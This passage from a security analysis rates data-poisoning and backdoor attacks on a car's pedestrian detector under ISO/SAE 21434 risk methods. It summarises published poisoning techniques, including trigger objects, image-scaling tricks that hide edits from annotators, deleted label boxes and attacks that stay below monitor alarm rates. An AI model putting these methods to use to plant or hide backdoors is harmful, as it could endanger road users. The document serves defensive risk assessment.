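The ratings from here on are illustrations, not results from Schröder and Breier. They assume severe impact, as in the pedestrian example. They also assume, in the attacker's favor, that a version of the attack able to pass evaluation would take about the same effort.

The run took minutes, so elapsed time scores 0. Using the toolbox takes a proficient attacker (3), who also needs restricted information (3) about where the data are stored and in what format. A home graphics card is standard equipment (0). The score for window of opportunity depends on how easily the attacker can write to the data. Easy access scores 1, for a sum of 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7, which is high feasibility and a risk value of 5. Difficult access scores 10, which raises the sum to 0 + 3 + 3 + 10 + 0 = 16 and lowers feasibility to medium and the risk value to 4.

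Elapsed time is the least certain of these scores. Under the standard, it includes the time spent finding a vulnerability, and an outsider may need weeks to find a way into a labelling site. The next table varies the elapsed time and keeps everything else fixed.

| Time for the whole attack | Easy write access | Difficult write access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 day | 7: high, risk 5 | 16: medium, risk 4 |
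| Up to 1 month | 11: high, risk 5 | 20: low, risk 3 |
| Up to 6 months | 24: low, risk 3 | 33: very low, risk 2 |

All four ratings appear, although the attacker uses the same toolbox and graphics card in every cell. The experiment provides good evidence about the equipment an attacker needs and fair evidence about the expertise. The ratings vary with the attacker's access and the time it takes to gain it. An experiment on a desktop computer cannot measure either factor, because both depend on the carmaker's site.

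### Attack vector and CVSS

Annex G offers two simpler methods. In the first, analysts look only at the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to get. An attack rates high if it works over a network, medium if it works from an adjacent network, low if it needs local access to the machine, and very low if it needs physical contact.

If the attacker can reach the label server over the internet, the road-sign attack's feasibility is rated high and its risk value is 5. If the server has no outside connection and a visitor has to plug in a USB stick, the feasibility is very low and the risk value is 2, even if the poisoned images are identical. Under this method, protective measures change the rating only if they change how the attacker gets in, so a server on which a second person approves every label change rates the same as one that anybody with a password can edit.

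The other method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which IT security teams use to grade software flaws. Analysts calculate the exploitability E by multiplying four weights:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, with a weight of 0.85 for network, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.20 for physical. C is the complexity of the attack (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high). P is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand (0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary account, 0.27 for an administrator's). U is 0.85 if the attack works without anyone else's help and 0.62 if another person has to do something, such as open a file. Abouelnaga and Jakobs print 0.75 as the highest value of V. This looks like a slip, because the maximum E of 3.89 that Breier and Hou give for a network attack requires 0.85. (That it equals the corrected damage sum above is a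 coincidence.)

E ranges from 0.12 to 3.89, and Annex G divides this range into four bands of about equal width. Feasibility is very low up to 1.05, low up to about 2.0, medium up to about 2.95, and high above that. Breier and Hou point out that a physical attack always falls in the lowest band. Even with the most favourable values for everything else, E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91.

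For the poisoning attack, with low complexity and nobody else's help, the results depend on the account the attacker needs.

| Route to the training data | E | Feasibility | Risk value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, no account needed | 3.89 | High | 5 |
| Network, ordinary account | 2.84 | Medium | 4 |
| Network, administrator's account | 1.23 | Low | 3 |
| Physical, no account needed | 0.91 | Very low | 2 |

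The rating in the third row is odd if the attacker is an employee. CVSS treats a required privilege as an obstacle, which makes sense for an outsider who has to steal it. A data engineer who administers the label store already has that privilege and is about as well placed as an attacker can be, yet CVSS rates the attack's feasibility as low. The attack potential method counts the same person's access as easy, and the sum is 7.

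Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite an earlier investigation of Annex G that found the three methods neither equivalent nor interchangeable. They add that the standard sets no threshold at which a company has to act. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. Under two of the methods, a company with that rule would not have to reduce the risk from the visitor with the USB stick. Under the attack potential method, it would have to if it assumed difficult access and a day's work.

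### What changes when someone publishes the attack

In October 2026, Breier and Hou compared the three methods for physical attacks on control units. In one case, the attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at a control unit so that it accepts software it should reject. The two simpler methods rate this attack very low whatever the unit's defences, while the attack potential method can give any of the four ratings.

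The first person to attack such a unit needs up to six months (17), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). The sum is 27, which gives a rating of very low. Once that person publishes the method, a follower needs about a week, so the sum drops to 11 and the rating rises to high. These sums assume unlimited access, as the car's owner would have. A workshop employee has moderate access, which brings the follower's sum to 15 and the rating to medium. For a stranger who would have to remove the unit and put it back unnoticed, the sum is 21 and the rating is low.

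Breier and Hou exclude supply-chain manipulation from their method and say that it needs its own interpretation of feasibility. Their numbers therefore do not transfer to training data, but their reasoning about publication does. Someone who had to invent the road-sign attack might have needed six months and expert skill. With restricted knowledge, easy access and standard equipment, the sum would have been 17 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 27, which gives a risk value of 2 for severe impact. Schröder and Breier instead took the attack from a toolbox whose developers had built on published research, and that attack has a sum of 7 and a risk value of 5.

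To avoid this jump, Breier and Hou rate a hardware step from the start as if the attacker were following a known method, unless evidence shows that each new unit needs new preparatory work. A vehicle can stay in service for well over a decade, long enough for someone to publish a method. They also reopen a decision whenever someone publishes an attack on a type of component that the vehicle uses. For the pedestrian detector, that would mean a new attack on the same kind of network or on the labelling software. The carmaker would need someone who reads machine learning research, which a vehicle security team may not have.

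### Who the attacker is

In Breier and Hou's examples, changing only the attacker can change the sum by up to 10 points, because attackers differ in their window of opportunity. That can change a rating by two levels. In the road-sign case, the sum is 7 for an annotator, who edits label files all day, and 16 for an intruder, who has to break in. Breier and Hou's rule is to take the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage. For the detector, that is an insider, so the sum to use is 7.

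Suppliers had complained about this factor well before 2026. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described their first months of applying the standard at a company that supplies carmakers directly. According to Breier and Hou's summary, attack potential gave inconsistent feasibility ratings that often did not match reality, and analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. Greiner and colleagues proposed modified scales.

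In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that feasibility ratings rest on subjective expert opinion, while the historical data that could replace it are hard to obtain. They instead estimate the window of opportunity by simulation. Their case study simulates one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth on two British motorways, and calculates the probability that the attack succeeds. Breier and Hou also credit them with finding that the window of opportunity does not separate remote attacks from physical ones.

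The idea of replacing opinion with data is useful for a labelling site, even though a traffic simulation is not. A carmaker can measure how many people can change a label file, how long their access lasts, and how many changes go through before anyone reviews them. But these numbers would not settle the rating, because "easy" and "difficult" have no agreed meaning for a dataset. For example, an annotator may have access for two years, but only to the images assigned each day.

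Poisoning makes the factor even harder to apply, because the attacker's need for access changes during the attack. A hardware attacker can buy a spare control unit and practise on it. A poisoning attacker can't buy a carmaker's private dataset but can practise on public images with a similar network, as Schröder and Breier effectively did. This practice needs no access to the carmaker, and delivering the attack may need only a few minutes of access. Smart card evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition on another card, but ISO/SAE 21434 has no such split. With one, engineers could score a poisoning attack as easy to develop and then argue only about how hard it is to deliver.

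### Credit for defences

A feasibility rating of "very low" implies that something resists the attack. Breier and Hou argue that until analysts have evidence of that resistance, they should score the step as though the hardware had none of its own. A description of a countermeasure is not evidence, because designs fail in ways their descriptions do not reveal. In one evaluation they cite, a check on single bits did little against laser attacks because a laser usually flips several neighbouring bits at once.

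The rule can change a rating substantially. In their example of a security chip that stores a vehicle's keys, the attack scores 8 points without evidence and 27 with a suitable evaluation report from the supplier, which lowers the risk value for severe impact from 5 to 2. If an attack with major or severe impact would spread beyond one vehicle or defeat a safeguard on which others depend, they ask for more evidence, and the team needs test results that it can review itself.

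Corrupted labels affect every car that runs the detector, so the stricter demand seems right for them. If a carmaker says that access to its labels is difficult because a second annotator checks each image, it could test this by planting wrong labels and counting how many the second annotators find. Until then, it should score the access as easy.

One objection is that most pipelines have little evidence of this kind, so nearly every path would rate high and the ratings would no longer help set priorities. Breier and Hou cannot rule out such overrating even for hardware, because the ten published attacks they examined all succeeded. They acknowledge that they can use such a set to find threats their method misses, but not harmless ones it exaggerates. I expect the rule to work best on the few points in a pipeline where one person can change many labels or replace a whole model.

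### An attacker without inside knowledge

Analysts often give points for secrecy, assuming that an attacker needs confidential design data. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption in a November 2026 simulation of a lane-keeping system. They compared two attackers who falsify the car's measured distance from the centre of its lane. One knows the equations of the vehicle's motion and the settings of its control software, while the other has only recordings of normal traffic on the car's internal network.

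The second attacker fits a statistical model to the recordings to predict the next position from the previous 40 readings of position, steering and rate of turn. The attacker also measures how far off the predictions usually are. During the attack, the attacker sends the predicted position plus a slowly growing error, so each reading looks plausible after the last. The control software accepts the false position and steers to correct it, and the car drifts out of its lane.

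Both attackers pushed the car about 1.25 m off course, where 0.9 m was enough to leave the lane, and kept it outside the lane for about 9.2 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. None of seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4% of readings, compared with a normal false-alarm rate of 1%. But the informed attacker's attack-potential sum was 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21, which means low attack feasibility, while the uninformed attacker's was 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8, which means high feasibility. With severe impact, the risk value was 3 for the informed attacker and 5 for the uninformed one.

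The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and travelled at 20 km/h, so the distances may not hold for an ordinary car on a main road. The attack also targets a moving vehicle and involves no training data. It still gives reason to check whether the attacker needs the secret before awarding points for secrecy. In the road-sign case with difficult access, lowering the knowledge score from restricted to public reduces the sum from 16 to 13, which changes the rating from medium to high.

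ud din and Ahmed also noticed that crude attacks received the same risk value of 5 as their hidden one, even when the monitors caught them easily. The standard's example formula for risk is R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility. They propose adding a factor for evasion:

R = 1 + I × F × E

Here E is the share of attacked readings that the best monitor misses, and is unrelated to the E in CVSS. Their hidden attack keeps a value of 4.91, while the value for sending random positions falls to 1.01.

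In a moving car, the factor can reduce the risk value too far, because detecting an attack does not by itself correct the car's steering. When the simulated attacker blocked the position signal, a monitor detected it immediately and the risk value fell to 1.00, but the car still left its lane for about a second.

The proposal suits a training pipeline better, because engineers can stop a model between evaluation and release. If poisoning left the road-sign network scoring 6% on ordinary test images, every acceptance test would catch it, so E would be 0 and the risk value would be 1. A backdoor that passed the tests would have an E of 1 and a risk value of 5. Annex G gives both attacks 7 points if they take the same effort.

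E is hard to measure for a trigger that the carmaker does not know, because ordinary test images do not contain it. Under Breier and Hou's rule on evidence, E would stay at 1 until someone had planted backdoors in trial models and counted how many the evaluation found.

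## Poisoning through the vehicles that collect training data

To poison a carmaker's dataset, an attacker has to get manipulated data into it, a step that Schröder and Breier's experiment left out. The attacker can first do this when cars record the street.

### How a car chooses what to record

A car's cameras produce far more video than a company can store or label, and most of it shows ordinary traffic. Carmakers have mostly recorded in bulk and sorted the recordings later on central servers, according to *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026). That still suits test vehicles, which return to a depot where staff can copy their disks. A customer's car usually has to send its data over a mobile connection, so selecting scenes in the car while it drives makes sense.

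Engineers call the conditions for saving a scene "triggers", but a backdoor also has a trigger, so "recording rule" is less confusing. Reis and colleagues describe three kinds of rule that depend only on the scene itself and a fourth that depends on how the scene compares with the existing dataset.

| Recording rule | Condition for saving a scene | Example for the pedestrian detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
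| Rule-based | A raw signal crosses a threshold | The driver brakes hard |
| Semantic | The scene has a certain content | A person pushes a pram at night |
| Error-based | Observed behaviour differs from expected behaviour | The driver brakes for a person the detector did not report |
| Dataset-specific | The scene differs from those already collected | A person wears a costume that no stored image contains |

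Error-based rules include shadow mode, in which a network runs without controlling the car and software compares its output with what the driver does. Dataset-specific rules often look for anomalies, because datasets lack rare situations.

Servers can filter the scenes again. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes AIDE, a system that uses models for images and text to find gaps in a dataset, retrains the detector and checks whether the retraining worked. New scenes can also affect the tests. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that collected scenes at Tesla lead to new automatic labels and updated unit tests. A planted scene can therefore help a bad detector score well, as can labels corrupted before the data is split into training and test sets.

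An attacker can't simply look up a carmaker's recording rules. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which presents an open-source alternative, describes the systems of Nvidia, Cruise and Tesla as proprietary. The rules also change, because engineers with a large fleet keep needing different data. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes using a language model to turn an engineer's request into a rule the car can run. The rules are worth listing as a separate asset, because someone who changed them could keep certain pedestrians out of the dataset without altering any images.

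### Outsider, owner and intruder

Three attackers could use this route, and a TARA should record them separately because they need different access.

| Attacker | Attack path | Access needed | Control of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | Places objects where collecting cars pass; the cars upload the scenes; the carmaker labels them and trains on them | A public road | None |
| Owner | Alters what their own car records or sends; the server accepts the upload | Their own car | None, except for detections that the car itself attaches |
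| Intruder | Breaks into the cloud store and alters or adds scenes | An account or a flaw on the server | Only if the labels are in the same store |

The outsider, who looks like the weakest of the three because annotators will label a staged scene honestly, could still use those honest labels to poison a model. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, describes a hypothetical attack of this kind. Someone puts up a sign shaped like a stop sign that reads "SHOP". Self-driving cars stop for it and report an anomaly. A human operator sees that it isn't a traffic sign and corrects the model, which learns not to stop for it. The attacker repeats this with several vehicles to make the correction more likely to end up in the model.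 After the next update, the attacker uses a sticker to turn the T on a real stop sign into an H, and the cars drive past.

For the pedestrian detector, an attacker would stage equivalent scenes with an object that the detector mistakes for a person and a reviewer correctly labels as something else. These scenes would look like useful data, because detectors need such corrections to keep vehicles from braking for people printed on advertisements. It is much less certain that the scenes would teach the network to overlook real people who share some feature with the object, because the same dataset contains many real people with correct boxes around them.

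Dede and colleagues rate the impact of their scenario as high. They think that a careful check of reported anomalies could easily catch the attack, but that the attack may be hard to find once it is in the model. They do not rate how much effort the attack takes.

An owner can do everything an outsider can and can also tamper with the recording before it leaves the car. Tampering requires more skill, but the owner has unlimited time alone with the equipment. The owner's disadvantage is that every altered scene comes from the same car.

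The intruder's path resembles the one in the road-sign ratings, where the sum was 7 if write access was easy and 16 if it was difficult. Dede and colleagues list three ways into a carmaker's back-end server: a known software flaw, a configuration error and a spoofed administrator account. In their scenario the intruder then sends corrupted models to the cars, but an intruder could also use any of the three to reach stored scenes.

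### Experiments on driving perception

Most early physical backdoors targeted face recognition. Han, Yang and colleagues described the first against lane detection in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their trigger was two traffic cones, one upright and one lying beside it, at a set position near the lane boundary. The combination looks natural on a road, but they did not find it in common driving datasets. They report a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the training data poisoned.

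Their detailed results measure the angle between the predicted and correct directions of travel. They tested four types of network, each trained on 3,626 images. On pictures with the cones, clean networks were off by 1.5° on average. With 20 poisoned images, or 0.55% of the training set, the average error was about 21.5°, and with 100 it was only slightly higher, at about 24°. On pictures without the cones, the poisoned networks did as well as clean ones.

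Han and colleagues tried two ways of planting the backdoor. In the first, the attacker adds the cones to an image and marks the lane in the wrong place, which requires control of the labels. The second leaves the labels correct but alters the image file. Training software normally shrinks images before using them, so the researchers changed the pixels to make the full-size picture show a right-hand bend and the shrunken one show a left-hand bend with cones. An annotator who checks the full-size picture finds nothing wrong. The second method produced errors of 21° to 35°. The attacker must know how the software shrinks images, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors the researchers examined used one of two common methods.

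They also tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into roadside trees.

Later road tests of a different lane attack were less successful. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that the attack worked on 57% of 100 photographs of cones, taken by day and night in four closed-road settings. Simulated rain, blur and partial covering lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. The network had to learn a lane position that was not in the picture, so the attacker presumably needs false labels. Even at these rates, the backdoor is dangerous if the attacker can leave the cones by the road all day.

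*CIS-BA* (2025) is the closest to the pedestrian example because one of its attacks makes a person disappear from an object detector's output. The trigger is the way objects in the scene interact, not a particular hat or piece of clothing. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time with one trigger and more than 95% of the time with several triggers in changing scenes. Teaching a detector that a visible person is not there normally requires removing that person's box from the training labels, so this attack suits a dishonest annotator, or an intruder who can reach the label files, much better than an outsider.

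Carmakers also collect lidar data, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that Rivian uses lidar recordings from customers' cars. In *MOBA* (2025), the trigger is a material with a chosen lidar reflectivity. The attacker puts it on their own vehicle, and cars with the poisoned model then fail to detect that vehicle properly. The network again has to learn a wrong answer for a visible object, most likely from false labels. The attack also worked on models that combine camera and lidar. This weakens the assumption that a second sensor forces an attacker to defeat two systems, at least where a single network processes both signals.

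*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks end-to-end driving through the world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop so that another module can plan the car's path. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The poisoned samples erase the rider from the scene, so the model learns to predict a future without the rider. The attack was stronger at a poisoning rate of 5% than at 2.5%. With this trigger, it succeeded in 92.5% of the world model's predictions and 86.2% of the resulting driving decisions.

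World models generally learn from the recordings themselves, so this attacker must alter the video but does not need to control labels, and checking labels would not help. The backdoor is also less precise than it appears from the headline figures. A rider in blue clothes activated it in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Tests with ordinary riders should therefore reveal that something is wrong, unless a clean model makes the same mistakes nearly as often.

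Han and colleagues assume a dishonest data vendor or annotation company, and *BadDreamer* depends on edited recordings. Someone with access only to the roadside could not plant either backdoor but could activate one already planted. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies networks that classify each part of an image, describes an attacker who fixes a trigger to the back of a parked car and never touches the victim's vehicle. A TARA should list planting and activation as separate steps, because the ease of activation may otherwise make the whole attack path look easy.

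### The outsider's rating

The illustrative ratings below are for an outsider trying to poison the pedestrian detector from the roadside, and they assume severe impact. Without a published method, the attacker needs up to six months (17) and expert skill (6). Knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment score zero because the attacker uses public information, an open road and ordinary objects. With a published method, the time falls to a month (4) and the skill to proficient (3).

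The second column of sums adds 10 points for a difficult window of opportunity, because the attacker cannot know whether the carmaker will select a staged scene.

| Published method | Unlimited window | Difficult window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 23: low, risk 3 | 17 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 33: very low, risk 2 |
| Yes | 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 7: high, risk 5 | 4 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 17: medium, risk 4 |

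The published backdoors rely on altered files or labels, so they do not quite give an outsider a method. The SHOP scenario describes a roadside route, but only as a hypothesis. On present evidence, 23 is probably the more accurate sum for the effort of a first attack. Breier and Hou score a hardware step as if the method were known, which would lower the sum to 7. There is a good case for following that practice here, because a dataset can stay in use through many versions of a detector.

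The 10 points for uncertain selection are harder to justify. Recording rules are more likely to save unusual scenes, and a staged scene is deliberately unusual. An attacker who owns a car of the same type may also be able to see when it uploads data. But rules that compare a scene with the existing dataset should stop saving it after the first few copies, and the attacker needs many. If poisoning 0.55% of the images were enough, as in the lane experiment, the attacker would need about 5,500 poisoned images in a dataset of a million. Error-based rules are more useful to the attacker because they keep saving the scene for as long as the detector gets it wrong.

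Analysts could instead count uncertain selection as time, because the attacker can use the road every day and mainly has to keep repeating the attempt. If the repetition takes longer than a month, the sum with a published method is 17 + 3 = 20, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. Analysts should use only one of these treatments, because using both counts the same difficulty twice. A carmaker could measure how often scenes are selected, instead of guessing, by staging harmless odd scenes and counting how many reach the training set.

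### The Cariad leak and flaws in back-end services

Public evidence is better for access to fleet data than for tampering with it. In December 2024, Der Spiegel reported that data from 800,000 electric cars had been available online for months. The data were in Amazon cloud storage used by Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary. According to CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024), they included owners' contact details and, for 460,000 cars, precise locations. Złotowski's question to the European Commission, *Data leak affecting owners of Volkswagen Group electric vehicles* (2025), also lists battery levels and the times when engines were switched on and off.

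A configuration error in two of Cariad's applications caused the breach, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the company on 26 November 2024 after a tip from a whistleblower. gHale (2026), in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot*, reports that the fault was in the service that received uploads from cars on the road, and that the company fixed it before attackers exploited it.

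For a TARA, the leak shows that a large carmaker can leave fleet data exposed for months and learn of it from outsiders. An analyst should therefore want evidence before scoring a similar data store as difficult to access. But the reported exposure gave read access, which does not imply write access, and the reported data were not camera scenes, so the leak is not evidence that anyone altered fleet data or could have poisoned a detector.

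Read access to a store of selected scenes could still help an outsider by showing which staged scenes the carmaker had kept. The window of opportunity could then no longer be rated difficult, and the attack potential sum would fall from 17 to 7.

A wider study suggests that weak services around the car are common. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 vulnerabilities in automotive software from January 2022 to September 2024. According to Öz (2026), in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*, external applications, including mobile apps, web applications and cloud services, had the largest share at 36.2%. Their share had nearly tripled since the previous decade. Chip systems and embedded software followed with 23.5%. Basu told gHale that some weaknesses were as basic as passwords nobody had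 changed since installation.

*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) found that 245 of 649 vulnerabilities (38%) were in cloud platforms. It also cites research that found that each connected car communicates with an average of 5.1 such platforms.

These are counts of reported flaws, which can rise because researchers look harder. Nordqvist (2026), in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, notes that public reports depend on what researchers and companies find and disclose. Öz reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the Gothenburg study's period appear in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Neither study measures how many flaws affect stores of training data. The counts are a good reason to include the intruder in the analysis, but they give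 little basis for choosing between 7 points and 16.

### Controls on uploaded scenes

Authenticated uploads work best against an intruder in the cloud store. Each car signs its recordings with its own key, and the training software rejects scenes without a valid signature. The intruder then needs a key to change a scene unnoticed, but can still delete scenes unless the carmaker keeps a signed list of them. Servers may compress images or blur faces, which invalidates the car's signature. The server then has to sign the new version, which makes it the obvious target for an attack.

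A signature identifies the car that sent a scene but does not show whether the scene is genuine. An owner who feeds false images into the system before the signing step gets a valid signature on them. An outsider who stages scenes does not need to defeat this control, because the scenes arrive from honest customers' cars.

Capping each vehicle's share of the data is meant to defend against an owner who poisons it. If no car may supply more than 0.01% of the images, an attacker who needs 0.55% has to control 55 cars. The cap should also apply within small categories, because a car that supplies a tiny part of the whole dataset could supply half of the images of wheelchair users at night. However, this could exclude useful data, since the only car in a remote place may be the only source of certain scenes. Caps do little against an outsider on a busy road, where many cars record the same object,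 or against an intruder who spreads the changes across many cars' uploads.

Anomaly screening could in principle catch all three attackers, but it could also remove the unusual scenes carmakers want to collect, which would leave the detector worse at handling rare situations. Dede and colleagues discuss a related defence that rejects inputs too far from the training data, but warn that it can be resource-intensive and only partly effective. Natural-looking triggers, such as traffic cones and delivery riders, make screening harder still because they are normal on a road.

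Screening for images that change when the software shrinks them is more promising. Han and colleagues suggest comparing each image with its shrunken version, but they left that test to future work. Two existing defences failed in their experiments. A filter meant to restore altered images left the cones in the picture, and removing the network's least active parts either left the backdoor in place or made the network worse at finding any lanes.

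Staged scenes need a different check, because each image is genuine and its label is correct. Reviewers could group the corrections by place and date and ask why several cars reported the same strange object on one street. An attacker could defeat this check by spreading the objects over many streets and months, but taking longer than a month would lower the attack's feasibility rating.

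## Tampering with labels at an annotation supplier

An attacker who stages a scene at the roadside cannot choose its label. An annotator can, without altering a single image.

### From camera scene to label file

An auto-labelling model draws boxes on many driving images before they reach the annotator, who then moves, adds or deletes boxes. Abbaspour and colleagues report that a recent model for outlining objects cuts manual work by 33% to 36%, with almost the same accuracy as labelling by hand. Reviewing the labels by hand is slow because an auto-labelling model's mistakes are hard to predict.

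Outside suppliers do much of the annotation. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, including a carmaker and an annotation company. Requirements pass through several organisations before they reach the annotators, who often don't know what the labels are for. An expert at the annotation company objected to 140-page instructions and said the company frequently revises its clients' guidelines.

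Reviewers check only part of the work, mostly by hand, because checking everything would cost too much. One interviewee mentioned a target of 95% accuracy. Another said that annotators trusted the automatic labels too much and simply approved them.

Twenty interviewees are too few to show how common each practice is, but their descriptions make it fairly clear which assets an attacker at a supplier could reach: the raw images, the label files, the labelling instructions, the annotators' accounts and the auto-labelling model.

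### Threat scenarios with STRIDE-AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* adapts Microsoft's six threat types to machine learning in a method called STRIDE-AI. Analysts first state the security properties the system should have. They then list its assets and the connections between them, select the relevant ones, identify the threats to each, and look for weaknesses that would let those threats happen.

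Analysts identify threats to each asset using failure mode and effects analysis, a technique borrowed from reliability engineering. They write down what the asset should do and how it could fail, then ask which security property the failure violates. Each property has one matching threat: tampering for integrity, spoofing for authenticity, information disclosure for confidentiality, denial of service for availability, elevation of privilege for authorisation, and repudiation for non-repudiation (nobody can deny what they did).

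Someone can compromise labelled data by deleting enough items, adding enough false ones or flipping enough labels, so the method assigns tampering and spoofing to labelled data. The same reasoning gives at least one scenario per asset for the pedestrian detector.

| Asset | Threat | Scenario | Does it lead to the missed pedestrian? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images | Information disclosure | An annotator copies customers' recordings | No, the harm is to privacy |
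| Label files | Tampering | An annotator deletes the boxes around people who carry a certain bag | Yes, the detector learns to ignore them |
| Labelling instructions | Tampering | Someone changes the rule on which partly hidden pedestrians need a box | Yes, honest annotators leave out the boxes |
| Annotator accounts | Spoofing | An intruder logs in with a stolen password and edits labels | Yes, and the log names the wrong person |
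| Auto-labelling model | Tampering | Someone installs a model that proposes no box for certain people | Only if annotators fail to add the box |

The method does not directly cover the rows for instructions and accounts. Its nearest entry to labelling instructions is "requirements", for which it lists only denial of service, and its asset tables have no entry for accounts. Changing the instructions could still be the most efficient attack of the five, because every annotator would then make the same mistake in good faith. In one of Abbaspour and colleagues' example requirements, pedestrians in the dataset may be up to 70% hidden. If someone lowered that figure to 40% in the annotators' manual, annotators would leave people half hidden behind parked cars unboxed, in the test images as well.

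*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* uses the example of a solar power company that predicts equipment failures. The company's data loggers sign every reading, which stops an attacker from injecting false ones. But the company adds labels later, on another platform, so the signatures don't stop someone from flipping them. Camera images signed by a car have the same weakness. A carmaker would need a second signature covering each image and its label together, and that signature would still be valid if an authorised annotator had entered a false label.

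### Leaks at Tesla, Scale AI and Mercor

In April 2023 Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' camera recordings over an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The story, published in Dawn as *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023), relies on interviews with nine former employees. Tesla had hired hundreds of people to label images, first in Africa and later in the United States, and gave them access to thousands of recordings. Seven former employees said their software could show where a recording was made. Reuters could not obtain the images or find out how widespread the sharing was, and some former employees said they had seen images shared only for legitimate work.

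This is good evidence for the first row of the table. It is indirect evidence for the other rows, since copying a video is different from altering a label, but it suggests that staff can misuse their access for years before the public hears of it.

A 2025 exposure at the labelling company Scale AI is more relevant to tampering. Business Insider found 85 of its documents in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. They included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google, and anyone with the link could edit some of the files. If the editable files included manuals, a stranger could have changed the annotators' rules. The clients were AI developers, not carmakers, though Abbaspour and colleagues list Scale AI among companies that have built data engines for automated driving.

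Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, confirmed a security incident in 2026. The cause was a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the attackers may have obtained datasets from Mercor's customers. Mercor was one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. An outsider may therefore get into a data supplier through widely used software, without finding a flaw in the supplier's own systems.

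None of these reports describes altered labels, and there appears to be no public case of anyone changing labels to harm a vehicle function. That is only mildly reassuring, because a carmaker that found such labels could easily take them for ordinary mistakes.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Labelling mistakes are common even without tampering. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. Missing boxes were the most common error. Missing boxes for objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to the annotators amounted to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes, two collections of street scenes. Including small and doubtful objects raises the KITTI figure to 57.4%, partly because its makers deliberately left some regions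 unlabelled.

Object detectors tolerate randomly missing labels surprisingly well. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) reports that removing a quarter of the KITTI boxes at random lowered the detection score from 0.629 to 0.593, and removing half lowered it to 0.518. *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) reports that newer designs are generally more tolerant of wrong labels.

An attacker who chooses which boxes to remove needs to remove far fewer. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) had already shown that false labels alone can create a backdoor, in settings such as crowd-sourced annotation. The attacker in *CIS-BA* can likewise change labels but not images or the training process. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. A short program can find such people from the label file alone, by checking that the top of the person's box is within the height of the umbrella's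 box and both sides are within its width.

The researchers found 1,779 suitable images among 118,287 everyday photographs, or 1.5%. Deleting the boxes around people in those images made the detector miss nearly everyone under an umbrella. The attack needed more than 0.9% of the images to work. On a road, this trigger would appear whenever it rained, which makes the backdoor dangerous. It would also be easy to find in wet-weather tests, unless the test labels also omit people under umbrellas.

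A label can also be harmful when the box is present and its class is correct. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, made the boxes around cars slightly too small. Their distance estimate depends on the height of the box, roughly as

d = k/h + c

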